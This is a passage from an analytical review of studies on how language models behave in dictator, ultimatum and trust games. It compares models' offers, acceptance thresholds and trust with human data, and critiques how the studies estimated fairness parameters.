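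Inequality aversion cannot explain hyper-fair gifts in the ordinary game, because giving more than half costs the dictator money and increases inequality. The square-root formula that Mei and colleagues fitted can fit such gifts only if the player values the partner's money more than its own. A gift of $7 implies a weight of about 0.40 on the player's own payoff and 0.60 on the partner's. The formula would need different weights to match Gemini's gifts in "BTC" and in "Bitcoin".

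Einwiller and colleagues list several possible causes of the generosity they found: biases from training, a lack of self-interest or goals, and reliance on fairness as a safe answer. A human dictator who gives away $5 could have spent it, but the models had nothing to gain by keeping the money, so their gifts may not have been sacrifices.

### Ten open-weight models

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran dictator games on ten open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. Unusually, the recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot, so a selfish dictator still offers nothing.

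They described the game in three ways. In the first, the model divided the pot with the user, called "me" in the prompt. In the second, the model was Player A and made an offer to Player B. In the third, the model advised Player A, and the prompt added that Player A wanted as many points as possible. The table shows the average offers implied by their regressions when the prompt asked for no explanation. It leaves out the size of the pot, which made almost no difference.

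| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
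| OLMo 2 13B | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Cook and colleagues suspect that models give generously because their training rewards answers that please users. If this were the main cause, offers should be largest when the user receives the money. Phi 4 and Llama 4 Maverick fit this prediction, but both Mistral Small models and both Phi 4 reasoning models offered more to Player B than to the user. Giving generously to a stranger could also please the user by making the model look fair, and this comparison cannot rule that out.

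OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 advised Player A to give away about half, although the prompt said that Player A wanted the most points. This advice is wrong, since Player A would lose half the pot by following it. These models seem more likely to have answered "half" out of habit, or to have misunderstood the game, than to have weighed the two players' interests. Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models could evidently work out the selfish answer, because they gave the right advice, or nearly so, but they still offered much more when they played as Player A.

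Some of the models' written explanations suggest that they misunderstood the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. Gemma 3 justified its minimal offer by predicting that the other player would prefer something to nothing. Both reasons make sense in the ultimatum game, but in this game a refusal would have given the model everything, so it had no reason to worry about one. A model's explanation may not give the true cause of its answer, but if these are roughly right, some of the apparent gifts were attempts to avoid a refusal.

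### Are the models more averse to inequality than people?

Cook and colleagues used the offers to estimate Fehr and Schmidt's two weights for each model. They assumed that a model's choices follow the formula with some random noise, so that offers with higher utility are more probable but not certain. If v(p) is the utility of offering a share p of the pot, the probability of that offer is

P(p) = exp(v(p) / λ) / Σᵢ exp(v(i) / λ)

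The sum runs over all the offers the model could make, in steps of a tenth of the pot. The parameter λ (lambda) measures the noise. When it is close to zero, the model almost always makes the best offer. The researchers then looked for the values of α, β and λ that made the observed offers most probable.

Cook and colleagues swap the letters α and β and give their estimates as logarithms. In the usual form, β (guilt) is between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the models, and α (envy) is between 1.1 and 2.3. The exception is Llama 4 Maverick, with a β of about 0.17 and an α of 3.3. Gemma 3 has no estimates because it always offered zero. For people, they cite a meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi whose averages work out at about 0.42 and 0.49. Cook and colleagues conclude that all the models they could estimate, apart from Maverick, are notably more averse to inequality than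 people.

These estimates are large enough to raise doubts. If they were right, eight of the nine estimated models would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead over the other player, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible. Nobody tested this by giving the models that choice.

There is also a problem with the method. Below an equal split, offering one more dollar raises utility by 2β − 1. Above it, one more dollar lowers utility by 1 + 2α. The predicted probabilities depend only on how large these two numbers are compared with the noise:

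(2β − 1) / λ and (1 + 2α) / λ

Dictator offers can determine these two ratios, but two ratios are not enough to determine the three unknowns α, β and λ. For example, the estimates for Phi 4 are an α of 1.82, a β of 1.48 and a λ of 0.31. An α of 0.66 and a β of 0.99, with λ half as large, would give every offer exactly the same probability. So would an α of zero and a β of 0.71, with a still smaller λ.

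The offers therefore fit many smaller weights as well as the published ones. For the eight models, β is above 0.5 in every version, which is higher than either human average, though perhaps only slightly. To that extent, the offers support the claim about guilt. They don't support the claim about envy, because they also fit a model with no envy at all. Measuring envy would require choices in which the model can end up with less than the other player, such as offers to a responder in the ultimatum game.

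### The same game as a currency exchange

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game. In one version, the user has returned from Japan with yen and can either exchange them at full value through a currency service or offer them to a friend or an acquaintance at a discount of p. If that person refuses, the user exchanges the yen at full value. In another version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount on a position that the trader could close at the full market price. The arithmetic is the same as in their dictator game, with the discount as the gift, and the selfish choice is again a p of zero.

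Most of the models became much less generous. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount in either currency version. Phi 4 Reasoning offered an acquaintance about 16% off in the yen version, compared with 36 to 44% in the undisguised game. OLMo 2 offered about 39%, or 17% when the prompt asked for an explanation, and at most 11% to the institutional buyer. Phi 4 was an exception and still offered an acquaintance about half. None of the models tested treated a best friend significantly differently from an acquaintance, although people usually give more to those they are close to.

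Disguising the game can increase giving as well as reduce it. Gemma 3, the most selfish model, gave nothing in every undisguised version, but chose about 13% when the gift was a rent reduction from a landlord to a tenant.

These results count against any account in which a model's choices depend only on the final payoffs, since the payoffs did not change. They are weaker evidence that the generosity in the original game is not real. A person who shares a windfall with a stranger may see no reason to give a bank a discount, and refusing would hardly be unkind. Cook and colleagues did not test their disguised versions on people, so nobody knows how much human generosity would have fallen. In the currency versions, the model also has to say what the user or the trader *should* choose, which makes it an adviser again. The Llama 4 models already recommended giving almost nothing in that role,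 so the disguise may have had little further effect.

### When the totals differ

A dictator who divides a fixed sum cannot show a preference for a larger total. In 2002 Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin avoided this limitation by asking people to choose between two allocations, which often had different totals. In one game, the dictator could choose 400 for each player or an unequal allocation with a larger total, and 52% chose the equal one.

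Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek play six of these games 100 times each. Without further instructions, the models chose quite differently from people, although their training data almost certainly included the original paper. Llama 3 70B tended to choose selfishly, while the other three tended to choose the larger total payoff.

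This affects how to interpret equal splits. A model that responds only to the total payoff, like the player with equal weights in Mei and colleagues' linear formula, may give half simply because no other split produces a larger total. The preference of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek for larger totals fits this description better than it fits strong inequality aversion.

Horton and colleagues then gave the models persona prompts stating that they cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff, or only about their own payoff. The models followed these instructions almost perfectly, with a few exceptions. In a game with a spiteful option, for example, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek failed to choose the more equal allocation when told to care only about fairness. A single sentence in the prompt thus influenced the models' choices more than their default leanings did.

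The researchers next mixed the three personas in the proportions that best reproduced the human choices. The best mixtures were 51 to 56% selfish and 37 to 49% devoted to the total payoff. The fairness persona made up 10% of the mixture for GPT-4o and none of it for the other three models. In a separate set of two-stage games, the mixtures had about half the mean squared error of the models without personas (0.094 against 0.182). Mixing personas can therefore make a group of model players resemble people more closely, though just over half of the players in these mixtures were told to be selfish.

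### Personas and moods

More detailed personas have been less successful. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3 families, all from 2024. Each trial gave the model a persona with random traits, including age, sex, education, income, occupation and personality type. The model and the recipient started with equal sums, and the model then received an extra $10 to $100 that it could share. In half the designs, it could also take money from the recipient.

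For most models, gifts clustered at nothing and at half of the extra money. In Engel's human data, about 36% of dictators give nothing, 17% give half, and the remaining 47% give other amounts. Few models often gave other amounts, even though every trial described a different person. Larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones.

Ma also checked whether traits and circumstances changed the gifts in the same direction as in human studies. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human direction on 10 of 14 factors, and GPT-4o on only two. The models matched people best on the social situation. Most gave more to a friend, or to a stranger they would meet after the game, and less when they had the option of taking. Friendship made no difference in the currency exchange, though, perhaps because a sale does not bring to mind the usual expectations about sharing with friends.

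Ma's analysis includes only trials in which the model calculated the payoffs correctly. Llama 3.1 70B did this in 96% of trials, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so in only 5%, so the results for Qwen describe a small and possibly unusual part of its play.

Cook and colleagues had similar difficulty with personas. They used 60 detailed descriptions of fictional Americans and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. The persona accounted for about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other six models. Those six mostly kept their usual offer and changed the reasons they gave. For example, when Mistral Small 3.1 was given the persona of an accountant, it offered 45% and cited professional values as the reason.

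Mood can have a more consistent effect. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had several small and medium-sized open models play dictator games with pots of $5 to $15. The researchers induced sadness either by describing the feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. Human studies have found that sad people give more. Under both methods, so did models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models that answered at once.

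After a prompt, the model typically wrote about the emotion as a fact that its answer should reflect. After the internal change, its written reasoning took on an emotional tone. The extra giving after a prompt may be only a correct guess about how a sad person would behave. The extra giving after the internal change is harder to explain this way, but neither result shows that the model felt anything.

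The odd-numbered pots in this experiment offer an untried test for inequality aversion. The models could give only whole dollars, so a pot such as $5 had no equal split. For every α and β that Fehr and Schmidt permit, an inequality-averse dictator keeps the spare dollar, because giving $2 has a utility of 3 − β, which is always higher than the 2 − α from giving $3. Inequality aversion therefore would not explain a model that regularly gave $3. Tak and colleagues report only averages over all the pots, so their results don't show how the models split the odd ones.

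### Newer models

Most published dictator game results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may not all behave alike. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates in games other than the dictator game, ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested three recent open models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. It gave them 15 sets of choices, many of which involved dividing money under varying terms, as in a dictator game. It then used their answers to estimate how much weight each model put on its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. The different sets of choices bring these aims into conflict, which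 makes them a better basis for such estimates than a series of equal splits.

The same models then played three games with a scripted partner, each lasting up to five rounds. In one, the players contributed to a common fund; in another, they tried to prevent a shared loss; and in the third, they drew on a resource that could run out. The weights estimated from the choice tests did not consistently predict what the models did in these games, so a model's gifts as a dictator are an unreliable guide to how it will treat a partner who can also act. A description that was fitted to one of the games, and that also allowed for short-sighted planning and random errors, had some success in predicting behavior in the other two.

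## Do models bargain and punish as people do?

A proposer in the ultimatum game may make a fair offer out of self-interest, because the responder can refuse an unfair one. Suppose responders accept an offer of 10 out of 100 with probability 0.30, an offer of 40 with probability 0.95, and an offer of 50 with probability 0.98. A proposer who cares only about money then expects to keep 0.30 × 90 = 27, 0.95 × 60 = 57, or 0.98 × 50 = 49. This proposer would choose to offer 40, which is about what people offer on average.

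Fear of refusal can explain an offer of 40 out of 100, but it can rarely justify offering more than half. A proposer who offers 68 keeps at most 32, which is more than an equal split would earn on average only if responders refuse more than a third of equal splits. For an offer of 90, they would have to refuse more than 80%. The human responders in Mei and colleagues' data would have accepted about 92% of equal offers, so any offer above $54 would have earned less on average than an offer of $50. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), citing work by Richard Thaler, reports that responders often reject very generous offers because they look manipulative or insincere.

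Refusing a low offer is a clearer sign of a fairness motive because it costs the responder money, but a language model that refuses loses only hypothetical money.

### Six models in both roles

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models as proposers and as responders, with pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised the user, against a person or another AI. As responders, the models stated the lowest share that they would accept or that the user should accept. The researchers ran each version 50 times per model in fresh sessions, asked for a reason as well as a number, and discarded answers whose amounts did not add up.

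| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini came close to the textbook solution in both roles. The two smallest models offered more than half on average, but they also demanded the most. Llama 3.3 70B's average offer was similar to people's, but it combines two different kinds of answer. With $10 to divide and another AI as the opponent, the researchers estimate that it offered about 92% when it acted for itself and about 20% when it advised a person.

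DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Llama also recommended lower offers than they made themselves, though the differences were much smaller. This resembles the dictator game results of Cook and colleagues, in which several models gave selfish advice but played generously. Selfish advice is compatible with concern for the other player, because an adviser owes something to the client. The advice does show that Llama 3.3 70B could produce a low offer when the prompt called for one.

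Most of the variation in each model's answers came from the size of the pot and the identities of the players. According to the most detailed regression, DeepSeek, for example, offered people about half at every pot size, whether it was playing or advising. It advised users to offer an AI about 10%. When it acted for itself against another AI, its offer fell from 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. As the pot grew, four of the six models offered smaller shares, Gemma offered larger shares, and GPT-5 mini's share did not change.

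Four models offered more to a person than to an AI, while Gemma offered people much less. Human players seem to react less to whether the other player is a person or an AI. Ozkes and Hanaki (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, although they gave up more money when a human would receive the algorithm's earnings. But Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair when ChatGPT made their partner's decision.

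### Were the generous offers meant to avoid refusal?

In many of the models' written reasons, refusal was the main danger, and the advice was to give up more of the pot to make acceptance more likely. Fairness often appeared as a means to that end. When Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, its stated reason was that this would maximise the chance of getting something. Other reasons were wrong, such as describing the game as zero-sum or appealing to tit-for-tat, which is a strategy for repeated games, when this game had only one round. Araujo and Uhlig conclude in a revised abstract that the apparently altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

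If the models made high offers to avoid rejection, they overestimated the risk. In the detailed regressions, Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10, but would have accepted about 2% in that AI's place. The stated reason could also be a justification that did not influence the offer. Araujo and Uhlig warn that the reasons do not show how a model reached its number, and they did not run a dictator game for comparison.

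They also calculated how much money the proposers gave up. They assumed that people accept any offer of at least 25% and refuse anything lower, and that each model, when it is the AI responder, accepts offers at or above its own average minimum. A proposer splitting $100 with a person can therefore keep at most $75. An equal split earns $50, which gives up a third of that maximum. An offer of $10 gives up all of it because the person refuses.

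Models that offered too much and models that offered too little both did poorly by this measure. When acting for itself, Llama 3.3 70B gave up about 96% of the best possible payoff because it offered so much. GPT-5 mini gave up only 8% against another AI, but 60% against people, who would have refused many of its low offers. The textbook solution is also poor advice when the responder is human. As advisers to people facing other people, GPT-5 mini gave up 92% and Gemma gave up everything, while DeepSeek, which recommended roughly equal splits, gave up only about 31%.

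The 25% cut-off is crude, since real responders do not all switch at the same point. The calculation can also give strange results for AI opponents. DeepSeek advised people to offer an AI 10% but demanded more when it was the responder, so the calculation counts every such offer as a total loss. The result does show that DeepSeek did not predict its own behaviour in the other role.

In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Their average offers were between 30 and 47%, close to the human range and without the extremes of the earlier study. They offered between 4 and 25 percentage points more to people than to AIs. They also demanded 11 to 26 points more when they acted for a person, whereas five of Araujo and Uhlig's six models demanded less. Gu attributes the more human-like offers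 to training with human ratings. That is possible, but the two studies used different models, and consumer chatbots also run with their makers' instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

### Do models offer more when the other player can refuse?

Comparing a model's ultimatum offers with its dictator gifts is a better test of strategy than reading its reasons. Polachek and colleagues ran both games on ten models, using instructions from an experiment by Andersen's team in Indian villages. They kept the original pots of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees and added one of 200,000 rupees. The prompt also told the model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees. They planned 150 answers for each combination of game, pot and starting money, or 3,000 per model.

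The table shows averages over the four original pots. The dictator averages come from the paper's results for each pot. The table uses the names GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which appear in the paper's list of model identifiers, although the paper elsewhere calls these models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
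| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |

Only the first five models offered more, as people do, when the other player could refuse. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed this pattern with the largest pot, which the averages leave out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered twice as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game when the pot was 2,000 rupees, but offered less in the ultimatum game with the other pots.

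The behaviour of GPT-4 and Kimi is hard to explain by any stable preference about who gets what. Suppose a player's favourite split as a dictator gives the other person 49%. As a proposer, this player would still prefer offering 49% to offering 23%, and a responder is no more likely to accept 23%. Fear of refusal can therefore raise an offer above the dictator gift but not lower it below that gift. This holds whether the player is selfish, generous or averse to inequality, provided it prefers its favourite split to both players getting nothing.

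Polachek and colleagues conclude that the models with lower ultimatum offers did not grasp the strategic difference between the games. The wording of the instructions may partly explain those lower offers. Both sets of instructions told the proposer that the smallest offer would earn the most, but the ultimatum version added that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero. A model that followed this added argument would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood that the responder could refuse. GPT-4 offered half in both games under the neutral wording of Mei and colleagues, which fits this explanation.

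DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In two published examples, it weighed the instructions' hint to offer one rupee against what it had learned about the game, which was that people often refuse offers below 20% and that proposers typically give 30 to 40%. At one point it wrote, "Maybe the answer expected here is 1." In both examples it was leaning towards 5 rupees out of 20, although its most common offer in the experiment was one rupee. Much of this reasoning concerned the experimenter's wishes, with rather little about the responder's welfare.

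A small change in wording also had large effects. The prompt began with an instruction to respond as if human, and a second version repeated this instruction just before the request for an answer. The repetition raised Kimi's ultimatum offers by an estimated 30 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 7. With the repeated instruction, Sonnet always offered 30%.

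The human proposers in India offered 24% of the smallest pot and 12% of the 20,000-rupee pot. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell each time the pot grew, from 6% to zero, but they were far below the human offers. The other models' offers changed unevenly as the pot grew. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, offered 23% of 20 rupees, 37% of 200 and 8% of 2,000. Nine models offered less when told that they already had 493 rupees, and the drop was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi. Actual earnings before the game had no significant effect on people.

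### Do models have more guilt and less envy?

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, used ultimatum choices to estimate the two weights in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. They gave nine models a competence test that required correct payoff calculations in more than 80% of answers. Six passed: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 13B. These models divided pots of $2 to $10 in whole dollars, with 100 answers for each question. Their average offers ranged from 46% of the pot for GPT-4 to 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

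Ross and colleagues report that the models had a higher β (guilt) than people and a lower α (envy), except for Llama 2 13B, whose α was extremely high because it rejected every offer. The guilt and envy findings are not equally reliable, because the method treats the roles differently.

For α, the researchers found the smallest offer s that a model accepted more than half the time. With a pot of P, the formula gives

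α = s / (P − 2s)

This is the relation between envy and the minimum acceptable offer in Fehr and Schmidt's theory, solved for α. A minimum of $1 out of $10 gives an α of 0.125. If $1 is the smallest positive offer possible, 0.125 is only an upper limit, and the true value may be zero.

The estimate of β is much less convincing. Ross and colleagues set

β = 1 − w

where w is the average share of the pot that the model offered. By this formula, GPT-4's average offer of 46% gives a β of 0.54, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 62% gives only 0.38. A proposer who offered nothing would have a β of 1, the highest possible guilt. The formula therefore runs in the wrong direction, as more generous offers produce less guilt.

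The method comes from a 2011 paper by Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann, in which w is based on a dictator's choice rather than an ultimatum offer. The dictator can either keep the whole pot or give each player the same payoff. w is the smallest equal payoff, as a share of the pot, that the dictator prefers to keeping everything. Someone with strong guilt would accept a small equal payoff, so a low w correctly implies a high β. An ultimatum offer cannot replace this measure. Fear of refusal also raises offers, so no simple correction to the formula would recover guilt from them.

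*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) reports the same pattern for Gemma-7B, an older and smaller model than the Gemma in Araujo and Uhlig's study. It offered nearly half but accepted any positive amount. Its estimated β was 0.542, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 typically found in people, and its estimated α was 0.454, compared with 0.6 to 1.0. The β matches the mistaken formula, since it is 1 minus an offer of about 46%. The α is also too high for a model that accepted everything. With whole-dollar offers and small pots, even a perfectly selfish responder would appear envious. For example, accepting $1 from a $3 pot gives an α of 1, and the average over pots of $3 to $10 is about 0.34.

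The models' behaviour as responders is the result that holds up in both studies. Apart from Llama 2 13B, they usually accepted lower offers than people do, so it is reasonable to describe them as having low envy. Some models may also have high guilt, but the evidence for that has to come from dictator games.

### When do models refuse?

Accounts differ on whether models readily accept low offers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes several earlier studies as finding that models reject low offers, as people do, unless the prompt tells them to maximise their own payoff. Mistral 7B's average minimum of 47% and Llama 2 13B's constant refusals fit that summary, while GPT-5 mini's minimum of almost zero does not. Models from the same period can behave completely differently, so the average over a group of them may be a poor guide to any one model.

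In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. As responder, each model had to accept or refuse €8 out of €40. Across all the persona prompts, the models accepted 80.0% of the time, and people in a comparable experiment accepted 81.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But five of the models accepted every time, whatever the persona, and another accepted less than 20% of the time. As the human figure shows, most people will accept a fifth of the pot, so high acceptance of such an offer is not unusual.

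The persona prompts described five degrees of selfishness. As proposers, the models chose between an equal split and keeping €32, and the share of equal splits fell from 91% for the least selfish persona to 17% for the most selfish. Among human proposers, whom the original researchers had scored with a personality questionnaire, the share fell less, from 90% to 34%. Acceptance rates varied less and did not move steadily in one direction. They were 69% for the least selfish persona, 92% for the middle one and 75% for the most selfish. The models' explanations changed far more than their decisions, and mentions of fairness almost disappeared as the persona became more selfish.

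Ferraz and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompts changed the models' language but not their motivation. The acceptance rates alone do not establish that, because a selfish responder and a kind one would both accept €8. The selfish one accepts because €8 is better than nothing, and the kind one because refusing would cost the proposer €32. Only a responder that dislikes the inequality, or wants to punish it, has a reason to refuse, which may be why the persona told to value fairness refused most.

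In the human data, by contrast, refusals became more common as scores for selfish and exploitative traits rose, with each standard deviation cutting the odds of acceptance by about 60%. Ferraz and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of this effect, but their figures show more refusals. Some human punishment thus seems to come from spite or resentment, so a model that refuses low offers would not necessarily have nobler motives than one that accepts them.

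When Tak and colleagues altered the internal activity of their models to induce sadness or disgust, most of the models rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often. Experiments on people have found the same effect. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the human experiments, since the game is so widely studied.

Some models also punish the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot and can then spend money to punish one another. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to punish those who had contributed most, while a 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors. Retaliation does not explain this, because the pattern was strongest in the first round and players who had received more punishment did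 not go on to punish more. Punishment sustains cooperation among people, but it did not increase contributions at any of the model sizes.

### Why offer so much and accept so little?

Most people will accept a good deal less than they offer. The gap is more striking in the GPT-4 that Mei and colleagues tested, which gave half as a dictator but was most often willing to accept $1 out of $100 as a responder. Fehr and Schmidt's theory rules out that combination.

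A player who cares about the other person's money has a reason both to give generously and to accept a bad offer, since refusing $1 out of $10 would cost the other player $9. Rarely punishing bad offers is therefore evidence against envy and against a willingness to pay to enforce a norm, but not against concern for others. Corazzini and colleagues describe Gemma-7B in much this way, as a "utilitarian agent".

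The models' generosity disappears easily, which is evidence against a steady concern for the other player. GPT-4 gave 49% as a dictator but offered 23% to a responder who could refuse. DeepSeek offered another AI half of $10 but almost none of $10,000. A player with steady concern for others might have a reason to vary its gifts, but it is hard to find one that fits these changes.

Another possibility is that the models try to prevent the deal from failing. Offering a lot and accepting any offer both serve that aim, and many of the stated reasons in Araujo and Uhlig's study support this explanation. A player with that aim should give little in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 fits this prediction fairly well, giving 4% as a dictator and 20% as a proposer, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and Kimi did the opposite.

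A model may also use a separate rule for each role, such as "split it fairly" when it makes an offer and "something is better than nothing" when it receives one. Both are familiar advice, and they need not be consistent. This explanation accounts for the mismatch between the roles more easily than the others do, and it allows a prompt to change one rule without changing the other. However, it would fit almost any combination of choices unless researchers can predict which rule a prompt will bring out.

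Accepting bad offers harms the person a model negotiates for, because an opponent who knows that the model will accept anything can offer almost nothing. People do not seem to expect models to accept such offers. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) found that people considered a refusal from a machine no less appropriate than the same refusal from a person.

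The uncostly retaliation game, which Ferraz and colleagues mention, could help distinguish responders who accept low offers out of kindness from those who accept out of self-interest. In this game, a responder can reduce the other player's payoff without losing any money. A selfish responder has no reason to prefer either option, an envious one punishes, and a kind one does not. If a model that accepts $1 out of $10 also declined to punish for free, its acceptance would look less like a simple preference for $1 over nothing.

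## Do models trust strangers and repay trust?

In the trust game, researchers usually measure trust by the amount the investor sends and trustworthiness by the share the trustee returns. A model can resemble people on one measure and not the other. In Mei and colleagues' data, for example, GPT-4 sent about as much as people did but returned about 50% more.

### GPT-4 and 53 invented people

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, tested GPT-4, several GPT-3.5 models, and open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. They had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. The prompt told the model to forget that it was an AI and be one of these characters. Before choosing an amount, the model wrote out the character's beliefs, desires and intentions. (A different team, whose first author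 is also named Xie, compared five companies' chatbots.)

The prompt gives the investor $10 and uses the standard tripling, so sending $5 gives the trustee $15. Berg's trustees also started with $10, but this prompt mentions no starting money for the trustee. Returning $5 therefore leaves both players with $10, so a trustee who only wants equality gives no profit to an investor who sends $5. Returning half of the $15 would give the investor a profit of $2.50.

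People sent $5.97 on average in the human experiment that Xie and colleagues used for comparison. Most GPT-4 personas sent more than that, and GPT-3.5 Turbo sent the least of any model. The researchers concluded that models generally show trust, which they defined as sending a positive amount within the budget and giving reasons that fit the amount. This standard is easy to meet, because a program that always sent $5 with a sensible explanation would pass.

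Their comparison with a tripled dictator game is more informative, because it separates hope of a return from generosity.

| Player | Trust game | Tripled dictator game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 |

Xie and colleagues say that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. Both sent more when the other player could return money, but the effect was much smaller for GPT-4. About 40% of what people sent depended on a possible return, compared with about 9% for GPT-4, so most of what looks like trust in GPT-4's play was money it would have given away anyway. The evidence for the effect in GPT-4 is also weaker, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for people.

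In the tripled dictator game, GPT-4 gave away an average of $6.30 of its $10 across 53 personas. This left it with $3.70 and the other player with $18.90, so inequality aversion cannot be the reason for its generosity. Some personas could have given $10 to make the total as large as possible, and others $5 out of a habit of halving. The personas may also have raised the amounts, since the published examples are nearly all admirable people, among them a compassionate paediatrician and a police officer devoted to the community.

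### Risk, chance and other people

To test reactions to risk, Xie and colleagues used a game with a yes-or-no choice. If the investor declines to trust, both players get $10. If the investor trusts and the partner honours it, both get $15; otherwise the investor gets $8 and the partner $22. The prompt states the probability p that the partner will honour the trust. An investor who cares only about average earnings should trust when

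15p + 8(1 − p) > 10

which means when p is above 2/7, or about 29%. As p rose from 10% to 100%, more of the GPT-4 personas chose to trust, and their curve was the closest to the human one. Some smaller models, such as Vicuna 13B, did not show this tendency. In a companion game, chance decided instead of the partner, but the prompt still asked whether the model would trust the other player. Comparing the two games therefore says little about whether a model treats a person differently from a gamble.

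Another pair of games more directly compared trusting a person with taking a gamble. In the first, players could keep $5 or take a 46% chance of $10, which is worth $4.60 on average. The gamble was taken by 21% of GPT-4 personas and 29% of people. In the second, the same 46% was the chance that a partner would honour the player's trust, and 72% of personas and 54% of people chose to trust. Xie and colleagues interpret the increase as a preference for trusting people.

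A simpler explanation is that players care about what the partner receives. Nobody else gains from the gamble, but in the trust game the partner gets nothing if the player declines and either $10 or $20 if the player trusts, for an average of $15.40. Trusting costs the player only 40 cents on average, so a player with a modest concern for others would do it without any faith in the partner.

Xie and colleagues also told the models who the other player was or how to treat that player. Most models sent more to a human than to another language model. GPT-4 sent 55 cents more than usual to a woman and 21 cents less to a man. Most models sent less when told that they must not trust the other player, but only a few, including GPT-4, also sent more when told that they needed to trust the player.

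### What "behavioral alignment" meant

The study's main conclusion is that GPT-4 has high "behavioral alignment" with people. Xie and colleagues use this term to mean that the same factors influence models and people, that their behaviour changes over time in similar ways, and that they give similar reasons. In AI research, alignment usually means that a system has safe or desirable aims, but a model could be aligned in Xie and colleagues' sense with people who behave badly.

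To study behaviour over time, the researchers had 16 pairs of personas play seven rounds and looked for three patterns common in human play. The trustee usually returns more than the investor sent, the returned share of the tripled money stays fairly stable, and the amounts do not change sharply between rounds. GPT-4 showed the first two patterns in 14 pairs and the third in all 16. GPT-3.5 showed the three patterns in 10, 9 and 7 pairs respectively.

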